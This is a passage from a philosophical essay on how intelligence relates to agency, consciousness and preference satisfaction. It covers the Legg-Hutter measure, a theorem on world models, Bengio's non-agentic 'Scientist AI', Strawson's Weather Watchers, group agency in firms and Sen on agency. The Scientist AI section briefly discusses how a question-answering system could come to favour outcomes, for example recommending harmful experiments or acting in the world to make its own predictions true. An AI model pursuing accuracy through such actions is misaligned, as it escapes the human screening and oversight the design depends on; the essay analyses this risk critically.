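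Suppose that the shortest programs for these environments have 3 bits and 5 bits, which gives them weights of 1/8 and 1/32. If there were no other environments, three agents would score as follows:

| Agent | Alternation | Slide | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates, but always rests | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/8 × 1/2 + 1/32 × 1/16 ≈ 0.064 |
| Never alternates, but climbs | 0 | 1/3 | 1/32 × 1/3 ≈ 0.010 |
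| Alternates and climbs | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/8 × 1/2 + 1/32 × 1/3 ≈ 0.073 |

The first agent scores about six times as much as the second, although it never learns to give up a small reward now for a larger one later. If we swapped the weights, the second agent would score higher, by 0.042 to 0.023, so the choice of weights matters. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to simplicity behind the weighting. The full measure covers infinitely many environments, and nobody can calculate it exactly because *K* is not computable.

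Legg and Hutter define "agent" broadly, as any rule that produces outputs in response to what has happened so far. A rule that chooses at random qualifies, and so does one that prints the digits of a mathematical constant. Scientist AI and a pocket calculator are also agents in this sense. The reward comes from the environment, and the formula does not require the system to want it.

Another of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins. If the coins are fair, "one" is right half the time and each of the other answers a quarter of the time. A system that only predicts can have the intelligence to supply these probabilities without having the goal of winning the prize money. That goal belongs to the player, who can use the probabilities to pick the best guess.

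Legg and Hutter mention the possibility of an intelligence without any objective, but set it aside because it would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. This seems wrong for a system that answers questions, since we can check and use its answers. Their argument against tests of prediction alone is better. They say that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator", and a pure predictor left alone at the foot of the slide would indeed never climb it. But this shows only that their measure counts a readiness to act as part of intelligence. If intelligence can also consist in solving problems, a pure predictor may still be very intelligent.

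### What a capable agent has to know

A theorem in Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), *General agents contain world models*, connects the two properties without relying on a definition of intelligence. It concerns agents that can carry out many different tasks, each consisting of up to *n* steps in order. The agent may fail, but its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times that of the best possible agent. The theorem shows that anyone who knows how such an agent would behave for each task can work out how its environment behaves. If *P* is the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain result, the error in the estimate of *P* is at most:

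*√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )*

For *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 if the agent can handle tasks of 101 steps, and at most about 0.0075 if it can handle tasks of 10,001 steps. So an agent that is good at long tasks must have accurate information about its environment somewhere in its rule for choosing actions.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two tasks. Imagine a robot facing a sticky door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes. We tell it to push the door 100 times and let it choose whether success means the door opening at most *r* times or more than *r* times. If *r* is 10, a competent robot will choose "more than 10". If *r* is 95, it will choose "at most 95". As we raise *r*, a perfect robot switches its choice at about 70, which reveals how often the door opens, even if nobody has ever asked the robot.

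Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a random artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some tasks, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The estimates were still good on average, and they improved as the agents mastered longer tasks.

The theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at getting immediate results without its behaviour revealing anything about these probabilities, so the theorem doesn't apply to every agent. Where it does apply, it shows that the agent has the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

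Richens and colleagues' theorem shows that a certain kind of agent must have a model of the world, but it doesn't follow that anything with a good model is an agent. They explain why by relating a model, a goal and a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Planning produces a policy from a model and a goal, while their method recovers the model from a policy and a goal. But a model alone does not determine a policy. A burglar and a night watchman might have exactly the same knowledge of a building, and we could not tell from that knowledge what either of them will do.

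This leaves room for Scientist AI, but it also shows how little separates it from an agent. Someone with an accurate model of the world can use it to find a good policy for any well-defined goal, without more experience. If a system already knows enough, a user might supply the missing goal by typing a single sentence.

### Choosing what to ask

A critic could reply that even answering questions well requires agency. No system can consider every theory or argument, so one that answers hard questions has to choose what to compute, and often what to find out as well. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that a program can test huge numbers of ideas in mathematics because checking them takes almost no time or money, whereas each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Much of the intelligence in biomedical research therefore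 lies in choosing the right experiment.

Bengio and colleagues propose that Scientist AI should suggest experiments according to how much each would reduce uncertainty about which theory is correct. In the example of the town with the contaminated well or the bad meat, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.88 bits of uncertainty. A perfect laboratory test of the water would remove all of it. Closing the well for a week would remove only about 0.46 bits on average, since the illness might stop or continue for other reasons. The system would recommend the laboratory test, and people would decide whether to do it.

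The system has no preference for the well over the meat, so in one sense it is neutral. But making healthy people drink the water might be just as informative as the laboratory test, and a system that ranked experiments only by the information they yield would then rate the two equally. Bengio and colleagues recognise this danger and want a second copy of Scientist AI to screen the suggestions, which seems to concede part of the objection. A program that searches for informative experiments does favour some outcomes over others, in Bengio and colleagues' own thin sense. Its safety then depends on the screening and on its inability to carry out the experiments itself.

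Choosing what to compute need not be a kind of action. A program can select its next calculation because that calculation usually improves its answers, without wanting the answer for anything. A woman who works out a sum in her head is doing something even if she doesn't move, because she has decided to do the sum, perhaps to find out whether she can afford a holiday.

We can judge a program's answers by their accuracy without accuracy being a goal that the program pursues in the world. The critic may say that the program at least wants to be right, but we can test this by asking what else it would do to be right. A weather forecaster who has staked her reputation on rain has a reason to seed the clouds, while a program that calculates the chance of rain does not, however cleverly it divides up its computing time. Consequence-invariant training is an attempt to keep accuracy from becoming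 a goal of this kind.

So the objection doesn't show that the Predictor must be an agent. It is stronger against a complete system for doing science, which has to get things done. Bengio and colleagues in effect accept this in their 2026 paper, where they put any agency the system needs, including for creative thought, in the scaffold. The Predictor and scaffold together may well be an agent even if the Predictor alone is not. Kenton and colleagues similarly found that the number of agents in a learning program depended on how finely they described it.

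### Agency without intelligence?

Some philosophers think that existing AI already separates the two properties, but the other way round. Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, argues that systems like ChatGPT are a new form of agency that succeeds without intelligence. He counts ChatGPT as an agent because it can learn, as it did when its developers used reinforcement learning to improve its replies. A sea wave isn't an agent on this view because, although it also makes a difference to the world, it can't learn to make a different or better one.

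That is a generous standard for agency. Kenton and colleagues would credit most of this adaptation to the training process rather than the finished program. Barandiaran and colleagues would add that the trainers set the standard for a good reply. Floridi also claims, more surprisingly, that such a system has no intelligence at all. But Legg and Hutter define intelligence as success at many kinds of task, so by their definition a system that succeeded in this way would have some intelligence.

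Floridi is instead claiming that there can be agency without understanding, which is much less paradoxical. He says that language models work on the form of a text and not on its meaning, and that they "do not think, reason or understand". He thinks we have separated successful action from the need to understand anything. The bacterium that swims towards useless sugar may be an example, if it is an agent at all.

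His evidence that ChatGPT understood nothing came largely from its mistakes. It made up references, struggled with simple arithmetic, and did not answer "Laura" when he asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. This was reasonable evidence in early 2023, but it is weaker now. In November 2026, Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the 23rd. This problem in theoretical computer science had been open since the late 1970s. The result concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. It shows that, for ordinary numbers, no fixed power of the table's size is an upper limit on how many additions and multiplications the calculation takes. Both companies also provided versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

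If intelligence is the ability to solve problems, Floridi's title no longer describes the best systems. They also reason, at least in the sense that they produce long chains of valid steps that no human had found. Nobody could have stored a proof in advance, the way the programmers of Block's lookup-table machine stored its replies, because the problem was still open.

Floridi's claim about understanding could still be right. Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones, but it doesn't check whether whatever wrote the proof understood why it works, and Lean itself understands nothing. A better test would resemble the experiment with the rat's food. We could change one assumption of the theorem and ask the system which steps now fail, whether a weaker result still holds, and why anyone should care about that result. A system that answered well across many such changes would be tracking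 how the parts of the proof depend on each other, and Floridi would have to say what else understanding requires. He could answer that it requires experience, or a life in which the result matters, but then his claim never really rested on failures such as the one about Laura.

A proof is also poor evidence of agency, because a system that only answers questions could have written it. A model that can use tools and send messages on its own is a better candidate for agency, even if it is worse at mathematics.

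## Beings that only watch and companies that decide: consciousness and agency

Many people would agree that understanding requires experience, and many would say the same of agency. On this view, a machine can move, answer questions and win games, but it isn't an agent unless it has experiences. It is also easy to assume that every conscious being is an agent, because all the conscious beings we know do things.

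### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, a race of intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground of their planet and deeply interested in the weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, and they understand that they live in a world of objects in space. But their bodies have no means of behaving, and nobody else could observe any effect of their mental lives. Strawson adds that they are "not even disposed to behave".

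A Weather Watcher who longs for sunshine has no tendency to try anything, unlike many people who are paralysed. A paralysed man who wants a glass of water may still be disposed to reach for it, and Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, suggests that part of his frustration comes from having dispositions that lead to nothing.

Strawson uses the Weather Watchers to challenge the theory that wanting something involves being disposed to act. If we can coherently imagine them wanting sunshine, then a disposition to act is not an essential part of desire. The example also matters for agency because it seems to describe beings who are conscious, and even have beliefs and desires, but never act.

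We often want things that we can't or mustn't bring about. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, mentions people watching sport, and a mother who wants her child to apologise without her prompting. If she did anything to get the apology, it would no longer be the one she wanted. But unlike the Weather Watchers, who never act on a desire, she acts on many of her others.

### Could a desire never move anyone?

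According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory explains desire in terms of action. In its more careful version, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. On this theory, the Weather Watchers have no desires. At most, they wish for sunshine, as someone might wish never to have been born.

Even if this objection is right, the Weather Watchers are not agents, because they are conscious but never act, whether we call their attitudes desires or wishes. But the objection threatens a narrower claim, that a being could have all the mental states that the standard theory uses to explain action and still not be an agent.

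Supporters of the action-based theory can also argue that the Weather Watchers have a hidden disposition to act. Suppose a Weather Watcher came to believe that humming brings out the sun. If she would then be disposed to hum, perhaps she had the disposition all along and lacked only the belief that triggers it. Strawson answers that she had only a disposition to acquire a disposition. Milligan reports that Michael Smith, in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998), treated this distinction as a quibble.

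Milligan defends the distinction by limiting what can count as a trigger for a disposition. Following Strawson, he says the trigger cannot turn the thing into an agent. Otherwise, a heap of the right chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the opera, since it would applaud if someone assembled it into an opera lover. He adds that the trigger cannot be a new belief about which outcomes are desirable or which actions would achieve them. Gandhi might have killed people if he had come to think murder was right, but he had no disposition to commit murder.

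Milligan seems right about beliefs about what is desirable, but less clearly right about beliefs about means. A thirsty man may not know there is a tap behind the wall. If someone tells him, he will go and drink, and we would normally say the news triggered his disposition to get water rather than created it. Smith's point may therefore hold for people who want something but see no way to get it. It works less well for the Weather Watchers, because they would need the capacity to try to hum as well as a belief about humming, and giving them that capacity would turn them into agents.

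Smithies argues in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure about it when imagining it happening, or displeasure when imagining it not happening. On this theory, the Weather Watchers can want sunshine without any disposition to act. If they came to believe that prayer affects the weather, their pleasure in the thought of sunshine would give them a reason to pray, even if they weren't moved to do so.

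Roughley agrees that desire doesn't require a disposition to act, but he sees no reason to think it requires pleasure either. He imagines "Disaffected Weather Watchers", who have lost the capacity to feel pleasure or displeasure but still set standards for the weather and notice when it meets them. He thinks the core of wanting is an attitude one could express as "Let it be the case that the sun shines", and that action and pleasure are only typical effects of it. He admits that we might not call this core "wanting" in the everyday sense. His creatures still have thoughts and beliefs, so he hasn't shown that a being with no experience at all could want something.

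### Is thinking already a kind of action?

A Weather Watcher might compare this morning's clouds with yesterday's, try to remember the last storm, or decide to stop worrying about the wind. If working out a sum in your head counts as doing something, so do these. Milligan points out that Strawson was concerned with overt behaviour, not with things like mental arithmetic, so Strawson could accept that the Weather Watchers act in their minds. But then they are agents, and the example no longer shows consciousness without agency.

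Strawson later argued that we do much less in our minds than we suppose. *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (Seli, 2017) explains Strawson's view that most mental events are not actions because we don't intentionally control what our thinking produces. When we try to remember a name, for example, we can turn our minds to it, but we don't control whether it comes. The only mental events Strawson counts as actions are acts of will and what he calls catalysis, which is preparing the mind to receive thoughts.

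Strawson's argument seems to require too much control for something to count as an action. An archer doesn't control the wind, but shooting an arrow is still an action. Even if Strawson is right, the Weather Watchers could be agents, because a creature that turns its mind to yesterday's clouds is acting to prepare itself to receive thoughts.

We can repair the example by removing this capacity too, so that the Weather Watcher's thoughts and feelings simply come and go, like those of someone falling asleep. A flash of lightning may draw her attention from a cloud, but only in the way a loud bang draws ours. Most of us are briefly in a state like this every night, and it is hard to see why a creature could not spend its whole life in it. So consciousness does not seem sufficient for intentional agency, although this is clearer in the repaired example than in Strawson's.

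The repaired Weather Watcher may still be a minimal agent if her body regulates what it takes in and gives off, but her feelings would have nothing to do with that.

### How a firm can have a view of its own

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right. List summarises their conditions for agency in *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2018). An agent has states that function as beliefs, representing how things are, and states that function as desires, representing how it would like them to be. It can also act on its environment on the basis of both. None of these conditions requires conscious experience. List admits that even a thermostat might qualify as an agent, but he thinks we gain little by describing it as one.

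A group agent needs beliefs and desires at the level of the group. The shoppers in a supermarket are not a group agent, because nothing organises them. Two people carrying a piano downstairs together are not one either, because we can explain what they do by their own intentions. It isn't obvious why a group's beliefs and desires would be more than a summary of what its members think.

Suppose a small firm has three directors, Ana, Ben and Carla. They all agree that the firm should buy a guard for one of its machines if and only if the machine is dangerous and the guard would make it safe.

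| | Is the machine dangerous? | Would the guard make it safe? | Should the firm buy the guard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the board's majority verdicts are inconsistent as a set, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. Most directors think the machine is dangerous, and most think the guard would work, yet most oppose buying the guard.

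The dilemma need not be rare. Each director can take one of four positions on the two premises, so three directors can combine their positions in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways. The dilemma arises in the six combinations where one director accepts both premises, another accepts only the first and another accepts only the second. If all 64 combinations were equally likely, it would arise 6/64 of the time, or about 9 per cent. On the same assumption, the figure would approach 25 per cent in very large groups, because both premises would win majorities about a quarter of the time, while only about a quarter of the members would accept both.

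If the board voted only on whether to buy the guard, it would decide against it but have no agreed reason to give a safety inspector. If it instead voted on the premises and drew the conclusion from them, the firm would buy a guard that two of its three directors oppose. The firm's view would then differ from that of most of its members.

This can also happen gradually. In January, the board tells its insurer that the machine is dangerous. In February, it tells a supplier that the guard would make the machine safe. When someone proposes buying the guard in March, the board must overrule most of its members, contradict what it has already said or reopen one of the earlier questions.

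In 2002, List and Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual views, treat all members alike, decide every question by the same rule using only members' views on that question, and always produce complete and consistent judgements. To be consistent, a group may therefore have to settle some questions against its members' views on them.

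The members' votes on the premises still determine the firm's view, so the dilemma does not show that the view is independent of them. A vote-counting program could produce the same conclusion, and few people would say the program believed it. The firm is a better candidate for agency because it also uses its conclusions. It orders the guard, checks whether the guard works and considers earlier decisions when making new ones.

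List also argues from social science. Some of our best theories, such as the economic theory of the firm, treat groups as having beliefs and desires, and he thinks we should take what our best theories refer to at face value unless we have a reason not to. This argument is less persuasive than the example of the directors, because scientists often use simplifications that they don't take literally. Engineers model water as a continuous fluid even though they know it consists of molecules. But List doesn't rely only on the success of these theories. He also thinks we have to explain how a group's internal organisation allows it to function as an agent.

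### Does the firm feel anything?

List distinguishes two senses of "consciousness", awareness and experience. Awareness is having information available for reasoning, reporting and controlling behaviour, and he thinks that groups can literally have it. For example, an organisation can attend to a scandal and change its rules, and a university closed for the holidays may "wake up" in an emergency. It doesn't follow that the university has experiences.

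To decide whether groups have experiences, List uses integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his collaborators. According to this theory, how conscious a physical system is depends on how much its parts depend on each other. To measure this, we divide the system into two parts, A and B. We hold A's present state fixed, choose B's at random and measure how uncertain A's next state is, in bits. Then we swap A and B, do the same and add the two results. The system is least integrated at the division with the lowest total relative to the size of its smaller part, and the total for that division is the system's level of integration, Φ.

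Suppose a system consists of two switches. If each switch reverses its own state at every step, randomising one leaves the other predictable, so Φ is 0. If each switch copies the other's state, randomising one makes the other's next state equally likely to be on or off. That gives 1 bit in each direction, so Φ is 2 bits.

Some evidence supports the theory. It could explain why the cerebellum seems to produce no consciousness despite having more neurons than the cortex, since the cerebellum seems to be much less integrated. When researchers send a magnetic pulse into a conscious person's cortex, the cortex responds with a complex, widespread pattern of activity. When consciousness fades, the response stays local or becomes uniform.

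List argues that Φ would be low in a typical company. Its departments depend more on what happens inside them than on each other, and most of its information processing takes place inside individual heads. He thinks that even if some members of the board behaved randomly, the others could keep it working in a fairly orderly way. Tononi's theory also holds that in a system made up of smaller systems, only the level with the highest Φ is conscious. The directors' brains would then be conscious, but the company would not.

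The argument about the board is doubtful when the board is small. If Ana thinks the machine is dangerous and Carla thinks it isn't, Ben's random vote settles the question. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues more generally that List rejects group consciousness too quickly, since a group could in principle be integrated enough to be conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. List accepts that a science-fiction group might have a high Φ, but he doubts that any real group comes close to a mouse.

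The theory is also disputed. Scott Aaronson has described a mathematical system that would do nothing but mechanical calculation but have a very high Φ. List replies that his argument assumes only that consciousness requires a high Φ, not that a high Φ guarantees it. That is a fair reply, but even this assumption is controversial. His conclusion that companies are probably not conscious has support beyond this argument, because we have no good evidence that any company feels anything.

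Ordinary opinion may also separate agency from consciousness. List cites a 2007 study by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz in which people were much more willing to attribute intentions to groups than feelings. Another study suggests that this difference partly depends on culture.

### Perhaps only the directors act

When a company signs a contract, a person does the signing, which could suggest that only people act and that "the company signed" is shorthand. According to *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024), Davidson thought that only human beings are agents, because an agent needs beliefs and intentions, and these require language.

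A firm's directors differ from a person's neurons in having reasons of their own. We can therefore explain what happens in a firm by its members' reasons, but we can't explain a person's signature by the reasons of her neurons. So the fact that a person does something when she signs, even though her neurons and muscles produce the whole movement, doesn't show that a firm does something when its directors act.

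Suppose, however, that the firm votes on the premises and Ben places the order for the guard. The firm bought it because the machine is dangerous and the guard would make it safe. That wasn't Ben's reason, since he doesn't believe the guard works. He placed the order because the board's procedure required it. Ana accepts the firm's reason, but she could not have bought the guard alone.

Someone who believes that only members act can say that the directors' votes, together with their willingness to follow the procedure, fully explain the purchase. This seems right about what caused the purchase, but it is less useful for predicting what the firm will do next. If a supplier wants to know whether the firm will buy a guard for a second, identical machine, the minutes are a better guide than the directors' own opinions, because two of the three would advise against buying one. This is a good reason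 to attribute a view to the firm, at least for those who agree with Dennett that beliefs consist in reliable patterns like this.

Even so, a firm is not a clear example of agency without consciousness. Tomczyk argues that groups can satisfy the three conditions for minimal agency proposed by Barandiaran and colleagues without being alive, but she thinks they do so only because of their living members. A firm's agency may likewise depend on its members' consciousness. The firm may have no experiences of its own, but it depends on Ana, Ben and Carla to notice things and judge them. The example shows at most that an agent need not be conscious as a whole, and leaves open whether there could be agents in a world where nothing was conscious.

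### A killing during sleep

In the early hours of 24 May 1987, a 23-year-old Canadian named Kenneth Parks drove 23 kilometres to the home of his wife's parents. He killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and seriously injured his father-in-law. Then he drove to a police station and said he had killed two people. He had been under great stress over gambling debts and a theft from his employer, but he got on well with both victims and had no apparent motive. At his trial, five expert witnesses supported his claim that he had been sleepwalking, and the prosecution did not contradict their evidence.

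The jury acquitted Parks of murder, and the judge acquitted him of attempted murder. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld both acquittals in *R v Parks* (1992). The main dispute was whether the law should treat his sleepwalking as insanity. He had started a car, steered it round corners and found the right house. If he really was sleepwalking, this behaviour was not voluntary, although it was more complex than most of what people do on purpose.

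Either awareness or control may have been missing. Canadian courts have described automatism, the legal term for such states, in both ways. In 1980, the Supreme Court described it as unconscious, involuntary behaviour. In *R v Stone* (1999), the majority preferred to describe it as impaired consciousness in which a person has no voluntary control over their actions.

Two cases suggest that control matters more to agency than awareness does. A woman drives home from work so absorbed in a problem that she pays little attention to the road and later remembers nothing of the journey. She is still the one driving, and if a street were closed, she would notice and take another. People with a neurological condition called anarchic hand may watch one of their hands undo a button or take food from someone else's plate while they try to stop it with the other. These actions are not theirs, even though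 they know exactly what the hand is doing.

Parks differs from the driver in that his own reasons could not stop him. His movements responded to bends in the road, but if he was sleepwalking, they did not respond to his affection for his mother-in-law or his knowledge of what a knife does.

Awareness may still matter because this kind of control depends on it. In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), Neil Levy discusses Parks and argues that people must be aware of what they are doing to check it against all their attitudes. That is plausible for human beings, but it concerns awareness in List's first sense, the availability of information, rather than experience. Some sleepwalkers later remember fragments of dreams, so Parks may have been experiencing something. If we learned that he had been having a vivid nightmare, we would have no more reason to think he killed her intentionally.

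List and Pettit's conditions for moral responsibility fit this distinction. As *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) quotes them, the agent must face a choice between doing something good or bad, be able to judge the options on the available evidence, and have enough control to choose between them. The firm could meet these conditions if it left a dangerous machine without a guard. Parks could not meet them while asleep, even if he had experiences and the firm has none.

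### Do reasons require feelings?

Someone could accept all this and still hold that intentional agency requires experience. If beliefs and desires depend on experience, a firm that feels nothing has no reasons of its own, however well its board works.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strawson thinks that a mental state can be about something only if it has some connection with consciousness. He also sets out an opposing argument in *Mental Reality*. If we share certain properties with beings that have no experience, and we call those properties mental in ourselves, it seems that we should call them mental in those beings too. Someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness could reply that the properties are mental in us only because we are conscious.

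Smithies gives a more detailed argument about desire, using an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man is in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and nothing about having a radio on appeals to him. Quinn and Smithies agree that this state explains what the man does but gives him no reason to do it. Smithies thinks the missing element is pleasure in the thought of turning on the radio. A company that feels nothing may be in the same position, since it pursues profit but cannot find the thought of profit pleasant.

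The example shows that being driven towards something is not enough to provide a reason to pursue it, but the missing element may not be pleasure. The man with the radios also cannot say what is good about turning them on, or connect it with anything else he aims at. The firm can do both. It wants the guard because the machine is dangerous, and it would cancel the order if an engineer showed that the machine was safe.

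Smithies also accepts that people can act without desire. He considers someone who does his duty but takes no pleasure in the thought of doing it, and concludes that this person doesn't want to do his duty but does it because he believes it is right. If so, a being might act for reasons without having any desires in Smithies's sense. To show that intentional agency requires experience, Smithies would also have to show that belief requires it. He is sympathetic to a research programme that explains beliefs by their relation to experience, but his argument in this paper concerns only desire.

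Experiments on rats raise a similar problem. Smithies describes work by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge in which raising the level of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, made rats work harder for food without making them show more signs of pleasure when they ate it. Some sought out food they seemed to find disgusting. Smithies suggests that these rats were probably motivated to get the food without desiring it. But the standard theory explains actions by desires, and the state that moves the rats seems to be different from the one that makes food pleasant. Someone can explain the rats' actions by the state that moves them without deciding whether to call it a "desire".

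Dung gives two reasons for defining agency without mentioning consciousness. First, consciousness is hard to define and study, so if agency required it, we would be as uncertain about which beings are agents as we are about which are conscious. Second, an independent concept of agency lets us explain differences between animals or machines that we would miss if we used only a concept of consciousness. For instance, we can compare how far ahead two animals plan without knowing what either feels.

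The first reason is practical and doesn't show that agency is possible without experience. It may be very hard to tell whether Vermeer painted a certain picture, but that is no reason to define a Vermeer without mentioning the painter. The second reason is better, because we do need a way to describe these differences. However, it only shows that such a concept is useful. Someone who thinks real action requires experience could use the same concept and call it something other than agency.

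Dung recognises that his approach is controversial. He leaves open whether a being without experience could have every kind of agency, and thinks this is partly an empirical question. His definition has the advantage of not settling that question in advance. Because it doesn't require consciousness, a finding that only conscious beings act for reasons would be a discovery about agents rather than a consequence of the definition.

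## A person whose wishes are all met: preference satisfaction and agency

Strawson's Weather Watchers get what they want when the sun comes out, though they did nothing to bring it about. People often get what they want in the same way, and someone could have every wish met by luck. Preference satisfaction is therefore different from agency, because this person would have all their preferences satisfied without having done anything to achieve it.

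Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, describes a device that comes close to doing this. He begins with a better-known machine that gives people any experience they desire while they float in a tank. He expects us to refuse a life in it, partly because we want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. He then adds a "transformation machine", which turns us into the sort of person we would like to be, and a "result machine", which produces in the world any result we would have produced. If a woman would have helped her neighbours push a car out of the mud, the result machine supplies her share of the push, so the car really moves and the neighbours get home. Nozick still finds it disturbing that such machines would live our lives for us.

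His machine copies what the woman would have achieved, so it doesn't fulfil wishes that were beyond her power. A stronger version could also end distant wars and improve the weather for her. The world would then match her preferences better than it matches any real person's, even though she had done nothing. Her preferences can be satisfied without her acting because satisfaction depends only on how things turn out, whereas acting depends on how they came to turn out that way. A person can also act without getting what they want, as when a man dives into a river to save a child and fails.

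Some of the woman's wishes may be about doing things, however. If she wants to write a novel herself, no machine can grant that wish by writing one for her. This may be why we dislike the machine, as someone who thinks that only preferences matter could argue, but it doesn't make agency a kind of satisfaction. We can't tell whether her wish has come true until we know whether she wrote the novel, and a person who cared only about outcomes could get everything she wanted without ever acting.

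### Sen on well-being and agency

In his Dewey Lectures, *Well-being, Agency and Freedom*, the economist Amartya Sen (1985) drew a related distinction between two perspectives on a person, well-being and agency, and held that neither "can subsume the other". Well-being concerns how well a person's own life is going, while agency concerns her pursuit of whatever goals she values, which may do her no good at all. Alkire (2008), in *Concepts and Measures of Agency*, gives the example of someone who volunteers at a homeless shelter until late in the evening, which advances her goals but leaves her tired and anxious.

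Sen's distinction differs slightly from the one the result machine illustrates, because other people can also achieve our unselfish goals for us. Keleher (2014), in *Sen and Nussbaum*, explains that Sen recognises "realized agency success" whenever a person's goals come about, whatever part she played, and "instrumental" success only when she helped. Suppose a woman wants peace in two countries but works in the peace process of only one. If both wars end, she has realised success in both countries but instrumental success only in the one where she worked.

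Keleher thinks the broader category is a mistake. Suppose Alex wants a chocolate cake, and Bailey bakes one by accident after picking up the wrong cake mix. Alex gets the cake, but it would be odd to say that Alex achieved this. Keleher's objection seems right if success as an agent means success in acting.

What Sen calls effective power lies between doing something and being lucky. We have it when other people control what happens but do what we would have chosen because we would have chosen it. Someone who posts a letter has effective power over its journey, and doesn't want to decide which van carries it. Keleher's clearest example is a family that buries a man in the family plot because he requested it in his will. He acted when he wrote the will, but he takes no part in the burial. The result machine also gives its user effective power, since it produces each result because she would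 have produced it. Effective power is worth having, and citizens of a democracy rely on it constantly, but a person can have it without exercising any agency at the time.

In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen (2005) separates the opportunities a person has from the process by which things happen to her. In his example, Natasha has decided to go out for the evening, but before she leaves, authoritarian guardians of society order her to go out and make sure she obeys. She ends up where she wanted to be, but Sen says they have still violated her freedom, because they left her no choice. If they had made her stay at home and polish shoes, they would also have taken away an opportunity. People who comply with a threat may still be acting, but Natasha's evening can match her preference without that preference determining what she does.

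Sen also uses "agency" more narrowly than philosophers of action do, because he restricts it to goals that people have reason to value. Alkire points out that this makes Sen's concept unsuitable for analysing oppression, cruelty or theft. Anscombe's man at the pump is acting when he poisons the household, whatever we think of his goal.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen complained that Sen had an "athletic" image of the person and, according to Pettit (2001), thought Sen overestimated "the place of freedom and activity in well-being". A baby whose parents keep her warm and fed is doing well without any effort of her own. Whether or not the complaint is fair to Sen, it gives us another reason to distinguish preference satisfaction from agency, since much of what is good in a life comes from what other people do.

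### What choices reveal

A more modest claim is that anything that has preferences and acts on them is an agent. This is true but uninformative, because acting is already part of the condition. To make the claim informative, we would have to identify preferences from behaviour without assuming that the behaviour is action.

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through their choices instead of speculating about their minds. If a customer takes tea when she could have had coffee on the same terms, she reveals a preference for tea. If her choices are consistent enough, we can represent them with a utility function, which gives each option a number so that she always picks the option with the highest number. Tea might get 3, coffee 2 and cocoa 1. The numbers need not measure pleasure or anything else in her head. Researchers have used similar methods to measure the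 preferences of language models.

Unfortunately, if we put no limits on the utility function, there is one for everything. Consider a rock on a muddy slope. In each of three seconds it either stays or rolls, so there are eight possible histories. Suppose it stays, stays again and then rolls. We can define:

*U(history) = 1 if the history is stay, stay, roll; otherwise U(history) = 0*

We assign 1 to the rock's behaviour and 0 to the seven alternatives, so the rock has maximised its utility. If it had rolled at once, we could have assigned the 1 to that history instead. We can do the same for any system and any sequence of behaviour, so we learn nothing about a system from the fact that it maximises some utility function.

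The obvious reply is that the preferences have to be simple, stable or useful for prediction. The rock's function is none of these. We could write it down only after watching the rock, and it doesn't predict what the rock will do in the fourth second. Requiring stability rules out a lot, including a customer who picks tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea. She has no consistent ranking of drinks, because tea would need a higher number than itself. We could still assign her a function by letting the numbers depend on the day as well as the drink, so that cocoa on Wednesday is a different option from cocoa on Monday, but we would then be fitting the function to choices we had already seen, as we did with the rock.

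The more options there are, the less likely random choices are to fit a stable ranking. With three drinks, there are three pairs and eight possible patterns of choice, six of which fit a ranking, so a customer who tossed a coin for each pair would seem consistent three times out of four. With ten drinks, there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns, of which only about 3.6 million fit a ranking. Coin tosses would produce one of these about once in ten million attempts, so a customer whose choices among ten drinks fit a ranking is almost certainly not choosing at random.

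A pair of scales would pass this test too. If we compare ten objects of different weights two at a time, the heavier side always goes down, so the results never form a cycle. "It prefers heavier things" is a simple, stable description that predicts very well what the scales will do, but that is no reason to think the scales want anything. Dennett could reply that, as with his lectern, talk of preference adds nothing to what we already knew about weights. That is a good reply, but it excludes the scales because of what explains their behaviour, not because of any fault in their choices. This is no criticism of economists, who usually want to describe and predict choices and don't need to define agency.

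We can also infer less about people's preferences from their choices when we don't know the alternatives. Sen observes that Gandhi, when he fasted in protest against British rule, was as badly nourished as a starving famine victim. Gandhi could have eaten and decided not to, but we can't infer any preference from the famine victim's not eating, because the victim had no food.

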